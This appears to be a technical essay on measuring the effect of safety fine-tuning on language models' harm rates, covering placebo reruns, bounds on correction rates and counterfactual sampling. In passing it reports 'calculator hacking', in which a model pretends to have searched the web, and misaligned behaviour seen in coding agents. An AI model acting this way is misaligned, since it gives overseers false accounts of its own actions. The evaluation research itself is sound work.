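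The same approach works when comparing an untreated model with a safety-tuned one. In the example, the evaluator would collect two answers per prompt from the untreated model, using the first to select the 95 prompts and the second to measure a harm rate of about 28.7%. New answers from the safety-tuned model to the same prompts would have a harm rate of about 14.3%, which gives the correct relative reduction of 50%. With only 95 prompts, these rates would vary quite a bit by chance, so collecting several answers per prompt for scoring would be better. The evaluator can also swap the untreated model's two sets of answers, repeat the calculation and average the results, so that all of those answers are used for both selection and scoring.

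Researchers should report the selection rule, because it determines which prompts the result describes. Some keep any prompt that fails at least once in several attempts. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues required at least one of five models to make at least one error in four attempts. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, kept attack prompts if at least one of several sampled answers was both unsafe and helpful, and used them to create training data.

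In the example, keeping every prompt with at least one harmful answer in four attempts would select about 261 prompts, and the untreated model would answer them harmfully 21.2% of the time when retested. Requiring at least two harmful answers would select only 81 prompts, with a harm rate of 43.0%. If one harmful answer is enough for selection, making more attempts can increase the false reduction, because prompts that rarely produce harmful answers get more chances to be selected.

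Another option is to select prompts using a model that isn't part of the comparison. OpenAI did this in a test of whether its models respond differently to users with typically male and typically female names. It chose more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, then compared three later models on them and found no statistically meaningful difference. Chance failures by the three models didn't affect which prompts were chosen, although a model that shares GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses would still be at a disadvantage.

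Developers may also train a model on the same failures they later use to test it, a problem that new answers don't solve. A good score might then mean only that the model has learned to handle those particular prompts. In the jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. Developers who collect their own failures can set some aside before training, preferably keeping close variants of a prompt together so that the test doesn't contain near copies of the training examples.

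### Rerunning the untreated model

An evaluator who has kept only the failed prompts can still correct the comparison by running the untreated model on them again. This placebo rerun should appear next to the result for the safety-tuned model. In the example, the report would give three numbers: 100% for the answers used to select the prompts, 28.7% for the placebo rerun and 14.3% after fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning is the difference between the last two.

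The placebo rerun has to use new random draws. With a fixed seed, the untreated model could repeat the same 95 harmful answers, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that luck played no part in the selection.

A placebo rerun can also reveal problems with the test setup. The original failures may come from real use, where web search and other tools behave differently than they do in a test. OpenAI checks for this by simulating the deployment of a model it has already released and comparing the results with real use. The model is the same in both, so the difference measures the error the simulation introduces.

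That error can be large. Williams and colleagues simulated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They think the prediction was too low mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real environment accurately. If an evaluator took the "before" rate from real use and the "after" rate from a test, an error of this size could look like a 95% reduction. Running the untreated model in the same test would expose the error.

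OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for coding agents. OpenAI took the opening parts of its employees' coding sessions and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue each one, with another model simulating some of the tools' responses. GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour in several categories, almost all of it of low severity. Both models produced new answers from the same starting points under the same conditions, so the same design would work for a collection of failures, although these sessions were not one.

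Even with new answers from both models, a test built only from prompts that failed will miss any harm that fine-tuning introduces on prompts the untreated model always handled safely. These prompts have p0(x) = 0, so they never enter the collection. Prompts that rarely produce harm are also easy to miss, since one with a 5% harm rate has about a 60% chance of producing no harmful answer in ten attempts.

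An evaluator can cover this gap by also retesting a random sample of the prompts that passed, again with several new answers from each model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) considers ranking apparently safe prompts by wording, meaning and similarity to other prompts, to find those most likely to fail when rerun. Such a ranking could help find hidden failures when retesting every prompt would cost too much, but estimating how common they are still requires a random sample or a correction for the prompts' different chances of selection.

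## The case for bounding the effect on outputs that would have been harmful

An evaluator can measure harm rates accurately by sampling new answers from both models, but can't tell from those answers which harmful ones fine-tuning corrected. The evaluator can still report the full range of correction rates compatible with the harm rates. If harm falls from 20% to 5%, the correction rate must be between 75% and 100%, however the two models' answers are paired.

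The economist Charles Manski has argued for this approach since the late 1980s. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, surveys the field that grew out of his work and describes the procedure. The researcher first finds the range that the data allow, given only how they were sampled, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the range. The result may be a single number, but that isn't the goal. Manski's reason, quoted in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023), is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". Koopmans and Reiersøl had already warned economists, in a 1950 paper that Molinari cites, against choosing a model because it would produce an answer.

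The warning applies to safety fine-tuning because more testing can't check an assumption about how the two models' answers pair up. No published study appears to report a range of correction rates for a safety-tuned model, and the nearest work concerns medicine. In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) bound the share of patients harmed by a change of treatment in simulated clinical trials. They describe two simulators with the same rates of each health state and of bad outcomes under each treatment, even though the change harms nobody in one and a third of patients in the other. They point out that running both treatments with the same random seed adds a causal assumption that the simulator's predictions don't contain.

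### From two harm rates to a range

Let c be the corrected share. Once we choose c, the two harm rates fix the other three strata.

| | Harmless under the safety-tuned model | Harmful under the safety-tuned model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful under the untreated model** | c | p0 − c | p0 |
| **Harmless under the untreated model** | 1 − p1 − c | p1 − p0 + c | 1 − p0 |
| **Total** | 1 − p1 | p1 | 1 |

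None of the four shares can be negative, which gives four conditions:

- the corrected share requires c ≥ 0
- the persistent share requires c ≤ p0
- the never-harmful share requires c ≤ 1 − p1
- the induced share requires c ≥ p0 − p1.

Together they give

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ corrected share ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

These bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower range follows from the two rates. Any c between the limits gives four nonnegative shares that add up to the right totals, so the data can't rule it out.

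The table also shows that the induced share is c − (p0 − p1), the corrected share minus the fall in the harm rate. Dividing the limits on c by p0 gives the limits on the correction rate:

max(0, 1 − p1/p0) ≤ correction rate ≤ min(1, (1 − p1)/p0).

In the running example, c is between 150 and 200 of the 1,000 answers, so the correction rate is between 75% and 100%, and between 0 and 50 answers are induced harms.

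The argument uses bounds from probability theory that Molinari credits to Wassily Hoeffding (1940) and Maurice Fréchet (1951). They limit how two random quantities can vary together when we know only how each varies separately. For two events, *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the probability that both happen as at most the smaller of their probabilities and at least their sum minus 1. Here one event is a harmful answer from the untreated model, with probability p0, and the other is a harmless answer from the safety-tuned model, with probability 1 − p1. According to *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025), these limits also give sharp bounds on the distribution of the effect Y(1) − Y(0) when the outcome is yes or no. Outcomes with more than two values, such as a severity score, generally need different formulas for sharp bounds.

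### The same question in court

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the same bounds for lawsuits and epidemiology. Suppose a worker fell ill after exposure to a chemical. A court may want to know the probability that the worker would have stayed healthy without the exposure. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity. In general, it is the probability that an event would not have happened without the exposure, given that both occurred.

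The correction rate is a probability of necessity if we treat the lack of safety tuning as the exposure. It is the probability that the safety-tuned model would have given a harmless answer, given that the untuned model gave a harmful one.

Tian and Pearl found their bounds by linear programming. They assigned an unknown probability to each possible combination of exposure and potential outcomes, required these probabilities to agree with the data, and calculated the largest and smallest probability of necessity that remained. When nothing else influences both the exposure and the outcome, the lower bound is

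1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the relative risk, the event's rate with the exposure divided by its rate without it. For safety fine-tuning, RR is p0/p1, so the lower bound is again 1 − p1/p0. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible. Tian and Pearl's formula shows why this is a cautious way to apply the "more probable than not" standard, because a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%. In the running example, the relative risk is 4 and the guarantee is 75%.

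Epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/RR as the fraction of cases attributable to an exposure. Tian and Pearl object that this is correct only if nothing confounds the comparison and the exposure never prevents the disease. Without the second condition, called monotonicity, the figure is only a lower bound.

Confounding isn't a problem when the evaluator sends the same requests to both models. It could be a problem in usage records if users chose which model to use. People with risky requests might have preferred the untreated model, which would raise its harm rate for reasons unrelated to training.

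A related quantity, the probability of sufficiency, addresses the developer's other question, whether fine-tuning creates harm where there was none. Tian and Pearl define it as the probability that an exposure would produce an event in a case with neither the exposure nor the event. With fine-tuning as the exposure and harmful output as the event, this is P(Y(1) = 1 given Y(0) = 0).

### When the range is narrow

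Developers commonly report the relative reduction in harm, 1 − p1/p0. When harm falls, this is also the lowest correction rate the bounds allow. If fine-tuning cuts a model's rate of harmful answers from 20% to 5%, the developer can therefore say that it corrected at least 75% of the answers that would have been harmful, without assuming anything about how answers with and without fine-tuning pair up.

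The developer can't add that fine-tuning did no harm elsewhere. The correction rate equals 75% only if the induced share is zero. For given harm rates, every additional corrected answer implies an additional induced one, so a higher correction rate isn't good news by itself.

The width of the range depends mostly on how well the training worked. When p1 is no larger than p0 and the two rates add up to at most 1, the correction rate has a lower limit of 1 − p1/p0 and an upper limit of 1, so the width is p1/p0, the fraction of the original harm rate that remains.

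| Harm rate before and after | Correction rate | Induced share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% → 1% | 95% to 100% | 0% to 1% |
| 20% → 5% | 75% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| 20% → 10% | 50% to 100% | 0% to 10% |
| 20% → 18% | 10% to 100% | 0% to 18% |
| 90% → 40% | 56% to 67% | 0% to 10% |

When training almost eliminates harm, the range is narrow because few harmful answers remain that could be either persistent or caused by training. If harm falls only from 20% to 18%, the range is much wider, since fine-tuning may have corrected a tenth of the harmful answers and changed nothing else, or corrected all of them and produced almost as many new ones.

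The last row might describe a set of jailbreak prompts that nearly always work on the untreated model. Its two rates add up to more than 1, so the simple formula for the width doesn't apply. Only 10% of the untreated model's answers were harmless, so safety tuning can have induced harm in at most 10% of cases. The bounds on the correction rate are therefore only 11 percentage points apart, even though the safety-tuned model gives harmful answers 40% of the time.

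In every row, the width of the range for the corrected share is the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1. Dividing this width by p0 gives the width for the correction rate. A test is therefore most informative about the strata when at least one model nearly always gets the same grade.

### Using the harm rate of each prompt

The overall rates leave out information that the evaluator usually has. If harm rises on some prompts and falls on others, the changes partly cancel. Kallus derived sharp bounds that avoid this by using covariates, which are features of each unit observed before treatment. His formula bounds the share of people made worse off when 1 stands for a good outcome, and the corrected share when 1 stands for a harmful answer.

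The best covariate in a safety test is the prompt itself. We apply the two-rate bounds to each prompt x separately and average the results over the test set, which E stands for:

E[max(0, p0(x) − p1(x))] ≤ corrected share ≤ E[min(p0(x), 1 − p1(x))].

Subtracting p0 − p1 from both ends gives the range for the induced share, and dividing the original ends by p0 gives the range for the correction rate. The bounds remain sharp because the data don't restrict how the pairings for different prompts relate to each other, so all prompts can be at their lower limits at once, or all at their upper limits.

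Suppose fine-tuning lowers the harm rate from 40% to 2% on half the prompts and raises it from 0% to 8% on the other half. The overall rates are again 20% and 5%. With 1,000 answers, 500 for each half, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Corrected | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 2% | 200 | 10 | 190 to 200 | 0 to 10 |
| 0% → 8% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
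| All | 200 | 50 | 190 to 200 | 40 to 50 |

The correction rate is now between 95% and 100%, compared with 75% to 100% from the overall rates alone. The induced share is now 4% to 5% of all answers, compared with 0% to 5%. The ranges are narrower because the untreated model never answered the second half of the prompts harmfully, so fine-tuning must have induced all 40 harmful answers there. At most 10 harmful answers can then be persistent.

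Rates for each prompt can settle a decision that the overall rates leave open. For the developer who treats an induced harm as five times as bad as a harm left in place, the overall rates alone put the net gain from fine-tuning between −50 and 150. With rates for each prompt, the gain lies between −50 and −10, so the developer should keep the old model or, better, use the new one only for the first half of the prompts. With a weight of 2 instead of 5, the gain is between 100 and 110, and the developer should release the new model if it has to use one model for all prompts. The sign of the gain is uncertain only for weights between 4 and 4.75.

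Rates for each prompt don't always narrow the range. These three test sets all have overall harm rates of 20% and 5%.

| How the prompts differ | Correction rate | Induced share |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt goes from 20% to 5% | 75% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| Half go from 40% to 2%, half from 0% to 8% | 95% to 100% | 4% to 5% |
| 15% go from always harmful to never, 5% stay always harmful, 80% stay never harmful | exactly 75% | exactly 0% |

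Kallus also proved that the range shrinks to a single value exactly when, for practically every value of the covariates, at least one of the two treatments always produces the same outcome. In a safety test, this means that every prompt has a harm rate of exactly 0 or 1 under at least one model. If the safety-tuned model never answers a prompt harmfully, every harmful answer from the untreated model must have been corrected. If the untreated model always answers it harmfully, every harmless answer from the safety-tuned model is a correction. How the two models' answers are paired matters only for prompts that both models sometimes answer harmfully and sometimes don't.

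All the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from prompts on which both models are inconsistent. An evaluator who wants a narrower range can list these prompts and see how much each one contributes. In the two-group example, all the uncertainty comes from the prompts whose rate fell from 40% to 2%.

All the prompts in the test set from the discussion of retesting, where fine-tuning halved every prompt's harm rate, are of this kind. Even if we knew every prompt's harm rate exactly, we could only say that the correction rate is between 50% and 100%. The 86% from a simple retest falls in this range, but the true rate could be much lower or higher.

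### How much detail the bounds need

An evaluator may not be able to collect many answers for every prompt. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, proved that four groups of prompts are enough to reach the sharp bounds if we group the prompts by which of four probabilities is largest: that the untreated model answers harmfully, that it answers harmlessly, and the same two for the safety-tuned model. Pooling the answers within each group doesn't widen the bounds, because the same terms in the max and min formulas apply to every prompt in it.

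In the two-group example, on the prompts where the rate of harmful answers fell from 40% to 2%, the safety-tuned model is more likely than the untreated model to give a harmless answer, with a probability of 98%. On the other prompts, the untreated model is more likely to give one, with a probability of 100%. If the evaluator needs only the lower bound, it is enough in general to separate the prompts on which harm fell from those on which it rose.

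Grouping by topic is simpler but may not separate these prompts. Liang and Wu also proved that splitting groups further never widens the true range, so an evaluator can start with topics and subdivide them later. With limited data, however, estimates of the bounds can be less accurate after subdividing, because smaller groups have noisier rates.

Researchers who study people rarely have covariates this good. Kallus reanalysed an experiment in which unemployed people in France received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. Without covariates, the lower bound on the share of people harmed by this move was zero. The available covariates predicted the outcome only weakly, but using them raised the bound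 above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the move must have harmed some people.

*Bounding, an accessible method for estimating principal causal effects, examined and explained* (Miratrix, Furey and colleagues, 2017) uses covariates to tighten bounds on effects within principal strata. The researchers studied 3,820 students who entered lotteries for places at North Carolina's Early College High Schools, where students start college courses early. They wanted to know whether a place helped more if the student would otherwise have attended a low-quality school, but nobody can observe which other school a lottery winner would have attended. The bounds still suggested substantial benefits for students who would have gone to a low-quality school and little effect for those who would have gone to a good one. The bounds required two assumptions about how students choose schools, which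 together ruled out four of the nine possible strata.

Unlike these researchers, an evaluator of language models can give the same unit's covariate, the prompt, to both models hundreds of times.

### Sampling error in the bounds

So far we have treated the harm rates as known. In a real test, the evaluator estimates them from a limited number of answers, so the ends of the range are uncertain too.

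This is fairly easy to handle for the overall rates. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) describes the usual approach, which extends each estimated end outwards by some number of standard errors. Most such intervals are designed to contain the true value with a chosen probability, wherever in the range it lies, but they don't have to contain the whole range with that probability.

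Suppose 200 of 1,000 independent answers from the untreated model are harmful, and 50 of 1,000 from the safety-tuned model. The estimated range for the correction rate is then 75% to 100%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 100%, extending only the lower end because a correction rate can't exceed 100%. With 10,000 answers from each model and the same harm rates, the interval would run from about 73% to 100%. More answers would bring its lower end closer to 75% but not past it. Reports should therefore give the estimated range and the confidence interval separately, because extra testing can reduce only the sampling uncertainty.

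Estimating the bounds from each prompt's harm rate is harder, because putting the estimated rates into the max and min formulas and averaging the results makes the bounds too narrow on average. The lower bound uses max(0, p0(x) − p1(x)), which replaces negative differences with zero. If the two true rates are equal, the estimate is above zero whenever chance makes the untreated model look worse, but it can never fall below zero, so the estimated lower bound is too high on average. Similarly, the min formula makes the estimated upper bound too low.

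Suppose the safety-tuned model is identical to the untreated one, and every prompt has a harm rate of 20%. The true range for the correction rate is 0% to 100%. An evaluator collects five answers per prompt from each model, on a large set of prompts, and computes the bounds from each prompt's observed harm rates. The estimated range will be about 48% to 99%. The evaluator would also conclude that at least 9.5% of all answers are induced harms, even though the models are identical. Even with 100 answers per prompt, the estimated lower bound on the correction rate would be about 11%.

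The bias is much smaller when most prompts have clearly different rates under the two models. In the two-group example, five answers per prompt would give a lower bound of about 95.4% on average, close to the true 95%. The bias is greatest when fine-tuning has little effect on many prompts, which is also when a developer might be tempted to look for evidence of a larger effect.

Statisticians have found this problem in many kinds of bounds. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) warns about it for bounds on effects that operate through an intermediate variable. In *Intersection Bounds*, Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009) studied bounds whose ends are the largest or smallest of several estimated quantities, and noted that the bias cannot be removed completely in general. They adjust each quantity for its own uncertainty before choosing the largest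 or smallest. The estimated upper bound is then at least as likely to be too high as too low, and the reverse holds for the lower bound, so the estimated range no longer tends to be too narrow.

For a language model, an evaluator can adapt the method that removes regression to the mean from a retest, using one set of answers to make a choice and another to measure its result. To estimate the lower bound on the corrected share:

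1. Divide each model's answers to every prompt into two halves.
2. Use the first half to decide on which prompts the harm rate seems to have fallen.
3. Use the second half to calculate the fall on those prompts, including any negative values, and count the other prompts as zero.
4. Average over all prompts, then swap the halves and repeat.

If the two models are identical, the first half will still pick out some prompts by chance. On average, the second half will show no fall on those prompts, so the estimated lower bound will be close to the correct value of zero. If the first half puts a prompt in the wrong group, the estimate will on average be lower than the true bound, which makes the range too wide. For the upper bound, we use the first half to find which of p0(x) and 1 − p1(x) is smaller, and the second half to estimate it.

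Kallus's method applies the same idea to data with only one outcome per person, where a machine-learning model predicts the rates from covariates. It fits the model on part of the data and calculates the bounds on the rest, then repeats this until each part has been used to calculate the bounds. In a randomised experiment with known assignment probabilities, poor predictions can make the estimated bounds wider than necessary, but the bounds remain valid with enough data. Kallus also provides standard errors for both bounds.

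Liang and Wu's four groups are another option. They advise forming the groups from separate data, or from one part of the data at a time, for the same reason. They proved that, on average, the estimated range is still too narrow or at best correct. But with only four groups, the rates are much less noisy and the bias soon becomes small.

Qi and Xiong use a more cautious method. They calculate a confidence interval for every rate in their formulas, set so that all the intervals are correct at once with 95% probability. They then report the widest range that any combination of rates within those intervals could produce. In 24,000 simulated tests, this range contained the whole true range every time, which they describe as a sign that the method is conservative. An evaluator who did this for each of hundreds of prompts would get very wide intervals, so the method works better for a few groups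 of prompts.

Very low harm rates create a separate difficulty. Kallus's theorem gives an exact answer for a prompt if the safety-tuned model never answers it harmfully, but no number of harmless samples can prove that it never does. After 100 harmless answers out of 100, the harm rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. Its algorithm uses the model's internal state to search first for continuations that are likely to be harmful, rather than relying only on random samples, so it can establish a lower bound above zero even when the probability is extremely small. An evaluator could use this to find prompts that look safe in ordinary sampling but aren't. On such a prompt, if both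 models' harm rates are tiny, the unknown pairing can add only a tiny amount to the width of the overall range.

### Narrowing the range with weak assumptions

Critics most often complain that bounds are too wide to be useful. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, add that the true value reaches either end of the bounds only in extreme cases. For example, when harm falls from 20% to 5%, the correction rate is 75% only if there are no induced harms, and 100% only if there are no persistent ones.

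Wu and colleagues suggest an assumption about the correlation between the two potential outcomes, which measures whether units that are harmful under one model tend to be harmful under the other. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two harm rates and this correlation determine all four strata. Harm rates of 20% and 5% already limit the correlation to between −0.11 and 0.46. Experts may not know the exact value, but Wu and colleagues think experts can often say whether it is positive. In medicine, for example, someone in poor health is more likely to do badly under either treatment.

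If the correlation isn't negative, the correction rate can't exceed 1 − p1, the safety-tuned model's rate of harmless answers. In the running example, the range then shrinks from 75%–100% to 75%–95%, and the induced share is at most 4%.

The assumption can fail, even though a prompt that is dangerous for one model is probably dangerous for the other. In the two-group example, fine-tuning made half of the prompts safer and the other half less safe. The true correction rate there is at least 95%, so a range of 75%–95% would include it only if it were exactly 95%. An evaluator can reduce this risk by measuring each prompt's harm rates and then making the assumption separately for each prompt. In the two-group example, that gives a correction rate between 95% and 98%.

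Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, also find that Tian and Pearl's bounds are often too wide for practical decisions, but they narrow them with whatever a researcher knows about which variables affect which. One of their methods uses a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. For a language model, this could be whether the answer opens with a refusal. The evaluator would have to assume that, once we know how one model's answer to a prompt opens, knowing how the other model's answer would have opened doesn't help predict whether the first answer is harmful. This is another assumption about how the two models' answers pair up, so more testing can't check it.

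These assumptions still leave a range, which can be wide. If harm falls only from 20% to 18%, ruling out a negative correlation narrows the range for the correction rate from 10%–100% to 10%–82%.

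## The case for assumptions that give a single number

A range isn't always enough for a developer to make a decision. Suppose one version of safety fine-tuning lowers a model's harm rate from 20% to 5% and another lowers it from 20% to 6%. The correction rate is between 75% and 100% for the first version and between 70% and 100% for the second, so the developer can't tell which version corrected more of the harmful answers. A range can also leave open whether to release a model at all, as it did for the developer who counts an induced harm as five times as bad as a harm left in place.

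An extra assumption can narrow the range to a single number. Jiang and colleagues defend this approach for studies of people, where ranges based on weak assumptions are often too wide to be informative. Estimates based on monotonicity and principal ignorability are simple to calculate and numerically stable, so they can serve as benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues warn, however, that data can't validate either assumption.

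For the correction rate, the one missing number is the correlation ρ between Y(0) and Y(1), which Wu and colleagues use to narrow the range. The corrected share is

p0(1 − p1) − ρ √(p0(1 − p0) p1(1 − p1)).

Any assumption that gives a single correction rate therefore amounts to a choice of ρ.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that safety fine-tuning never makes a harmless unit harmful. The induced stratum is then empty, so every harmful answer from the safety-tuned model is persistent. The correction rate therefore equals its lower bound of 1 − p1/p0, which is 75% in the running example.

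The assumption that fine-tuning creates no new harmful answers is most attractive when the alternatives seem implausible. If harm falls only from 20% to 18% of 1,000 answers, a correction rate of 100% would mean that fine-tuning fixed all 200 harmful answers and created 180 new ones. A developer may reasonably think that fixing 20 and creating none is closer to the truth.

Sometimes the design of a study guarantees monotonicity. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, give the example of a trial whose control patients have no access to the drug. The equivalent for a language model would be a filter that reads each finished answer from the untreated model and leaves it unchanged or replaces it with a fixed refusal. This filter can't turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee monotonicity, because it changes the model's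 weights, which can raise or lower the probability of any token.

Harm rates can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. The assumption fails in the two-group example, where the rate rose from 0% to 8% on half the prompts. A weaker version, that fine-tuning changes answers to each prompt only in the direction that the prompt's harm rate moved, still works there. It gives a correction rate of 95% and an induced share of 4%, the lower end of each range. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, build the direction of the average change into their definition in the same way as this weaker version.

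Ding and Lu recommend that researchers always check how much their results depend on the assumption. They use a ratio ξ, which here is the number of induced harms per corrected harm. For a given ξ, the corrected share is (p0 − p1)/(1 − ξ). With the harm rates in the running example, ξ can be at most 0.25. If fine-tuning induces one harm for every ten it corrects, the correction rate is 83% instead of 75%. If it induces one for every five, the rate is 94%.

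The correction rate therefore rises as violations of monotonicity become more common. A developer who assumes monotonicity reports the lowest possible correction rate, which looks cautious, but also reports an induced share of zero, the most favourable value possible.

### Principal ignorability

Monotonicity determines the size of each stratum, but a developer may also want to know about another outcome within a stratum, such as how often the model refuses. Suppose 40% of the untreated model's answers to a prompt are harmful, while the safety-tuned model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and refuses 45% of the time. Under monotonicity, 60% of units are never harmful and 30% are corrected. A refusal is a harmless answer, so all the refusals come from these two strata, but the answers don't show which stratum each one comes from. If the safety-tuned model refuses in every corrected unit,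 it refuses in only 15 of every 60 never-harmful units, or 25%. If it refuses only in never-harmful units, it does so in 45 of every 60, or 75%.

Principal ignorability is the assumption that stratum membership does not help predict the outcome once the measured features, here the prompt, are known. Half of the safety-tuned model's harmless answers are refusals, so under this assumption it refuses in half of the never-harmful units and half of the corrected ones.

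This could easily be wrong, because refusing is an obvious way to avoid a harmful answer, so refusals may be more common among corrected units. Ding and Lu measure this kind of failure with the ratio of the average outcomes in the two strata. If refusals are twice as common among corrected units as among never-harmful ones, the refusal rate among the latter is 37.5% instead of 50%.

Wu and Antonelli (2024), in *Partial Identification of Principal Causal Effects Under Violations of Principal Ignorability*, examined whether a statistical model of the outcome could replace the assumption. They studied a simple model in which the outcome depends linearly on both potential values of the variable that defines the strata. Even if this model is correct and researchers know the correlation between those two values, then leaving aside the covariates, the data provide only ten equations for eleven unknowns,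 so the effects within strata can take a range of values.

Wu and Antonelli propose two weaker assumptions to narrow this range. One is that the observed and unobserved values affect the outcome in the same direction, and the other is that the unobserved value has no more influence than the observed one. They also show that researchers can learn the correlation between the two potential values from outcome data only if principal ignorability fails and they already know the statistical model's other parameters. An evaluator therefore can't count on learning from refusals how the two models' harmful answers are correlated.

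Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, derive ranges that don't depend on a model of the outcome. They suppose that an unmeasured feature is up to a times as common in one stratum as in the other and multiplies the average outcome by up to b. The average outcomes in the two strata can then differ by a factor of at most

ab/(a + b − 1).

If a and b are both 3.4, this bounding factor is about 2. In the refusal example, if the refusal rates and the non-refusal rates each differ by at most a factor of 2, the refusal rate in the never-harmful stratum is between 40% and 60%. A factor of 1 gives the single value of 50%, and a very large factor gives the full range of 25% to 75%.

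Chen and colleagues judge what strength is realistic for the unmeasured feature by comparing it with measured ones. They reanalysed a survey of 5,882 people to estimate how damp or mouldy housing affects depression among people it makes physically ill. None of the measured features, such as smoking and employment, was strong enough to explain away the effect. In data on 9,240 people from Job Corps, a US training programme, age and education were both strong enough, so the conclusions from that data are more fragile. An evaluator could run the same check with features such as a prompt's topic or length.

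### When the outcome is the harm itself

For the correction rate, harm both defines the strata and serves as the outcome, so principal ignorability needs restating. Jiang and colleagues' version equates the average outcomes of two strata that look the same under one treatment. If the outcome is what makes them look the same, the averages are equal by definition and the assumption adds nothing. A more useful version is that, once we know the prompt, belonging to the target stratum doesn't help predict Y(1). Y(0) and Y(1) are then independent given the prompt, and the correction rate is

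E[p0(x)(1 − p1(x))] / E[p0(x)].

This is 95% if every prompt's harm rate falls from 20% to 5%, 98% in the two-group example, and 86% on the test set where fine-tuning halved every prompt's harm rate.

The formula requires each prompt's harm rate. Using only that last test set's overall rates of 9.5% and 4.75% would give 95% instead of 86%. The same prompts tend to produce harmful responses from both models, so the two outcomes aren't independent across the whole test set.

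An evaluator of language models can make the two answers independent given the prompt by sampling the two models with unrelated random numbers, because the prompt is then the only thing the answers share. The independence assumption is hard to defend in medicine, where a patient's health affects the outcome under either treatment.

The resulting number is useful to someone who gets a harmful answer from the old model and sends the same prompt to the new one. On this test set, the new answer has an 86% chance of being harmless. But the placebo rerun showed that fine-tuning accounts for only part of that 86%.

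Independence also conflicts with monotonicity. When the evaluator samples the models separately, the induced share on prompt x is (1 − p0(x)) p1(x). Monotonicity requires this share to be zero, which happens only if the untreated model always answers the prompt harmfully or the safety-tuned model never does. Medical researchers often combine monotonicity with principal ignorability, but an evaluator estimating the correction rate usually has to choose between them.

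They can also report results for assumptions in between. Ding and Lu's ratio ξ, Wu and colleagues' correlation ρ, and Chen and colleagues' odds ratio are three scales for the same unknown. The odds ratio equals (persistent × never harmful) / (corrected × induced). The table below shows all three for 1,000 answers, assuming every prompt's harm rate falls from 20% to 5%.

| Pairing of the answers | ρ | ξ | Odds ratio | Corrected | Induced | Correction rate |
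|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.46 | 0 | infinite | 150 | 0 | 75% |
| In between | 0.30 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 164 | 14 | 82% |
| In between | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 181 | 31 | 91% |
| Independent | 0 | 0.21 | 1 | 190 | 40 | 95% |
| As opposed as possible | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 100% |

Wu and colleagues point out that an upper limit on the correlation implies a lower limit on the number of harms fine-tuning induced. An evaluator who is confident that ρ is no higher than 0.30 must conclude that fine-tuning induced at least 14 harms, even though the average harm rate fell.

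### Giving both models the same random numbers

An evaluator can also create a link between the two models' answers by giving both models the same random numbers, or noise. The usual way to do this is Gumbel-max sampling, which chooses each token in four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The sampler draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution. To get one, it can draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculate −log(−log u).
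3. The sampler adds each token's random number to the logarithm of its probability.
4. The sampler picks the token with the highest total.

Over many draws, each token comes up in proportion to its probability. To couple two models, the evaluator reuses the random numbers from step 2 and repeats the other steps with the second model's probabilities. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save memory by storing the state of the random number generator and recreating all the numbers from it.

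Suppose a model can begin its response only with "Sure", which leads to a harmful answer, or "Sorry", which leads to a refusal. The probability of "Sure" is 0.4 for the untreated model and 0.3 for the safety-tuned model. Three possible draws show how the coupling works.

| Random numbers | Totals, untreated model | Totals, safety-tuned model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.30, Sorry 0.20 | Sure −0.62, **Sorry −0.31** | Sure −0.90, **Sorry −0.16** | Never harmful |
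| Sure 0.90, Sorry 0.20 | **Sure −0.02**, Sorry −0.31 | Sure −0.30, **Sorry −0.16** | Corrected |
| Sure 1.50, Sorry 0.20 | **Sure 0.58**, Sorry −0.31 | **Sure 0.30**, Sorry −0.16 | Persistent |

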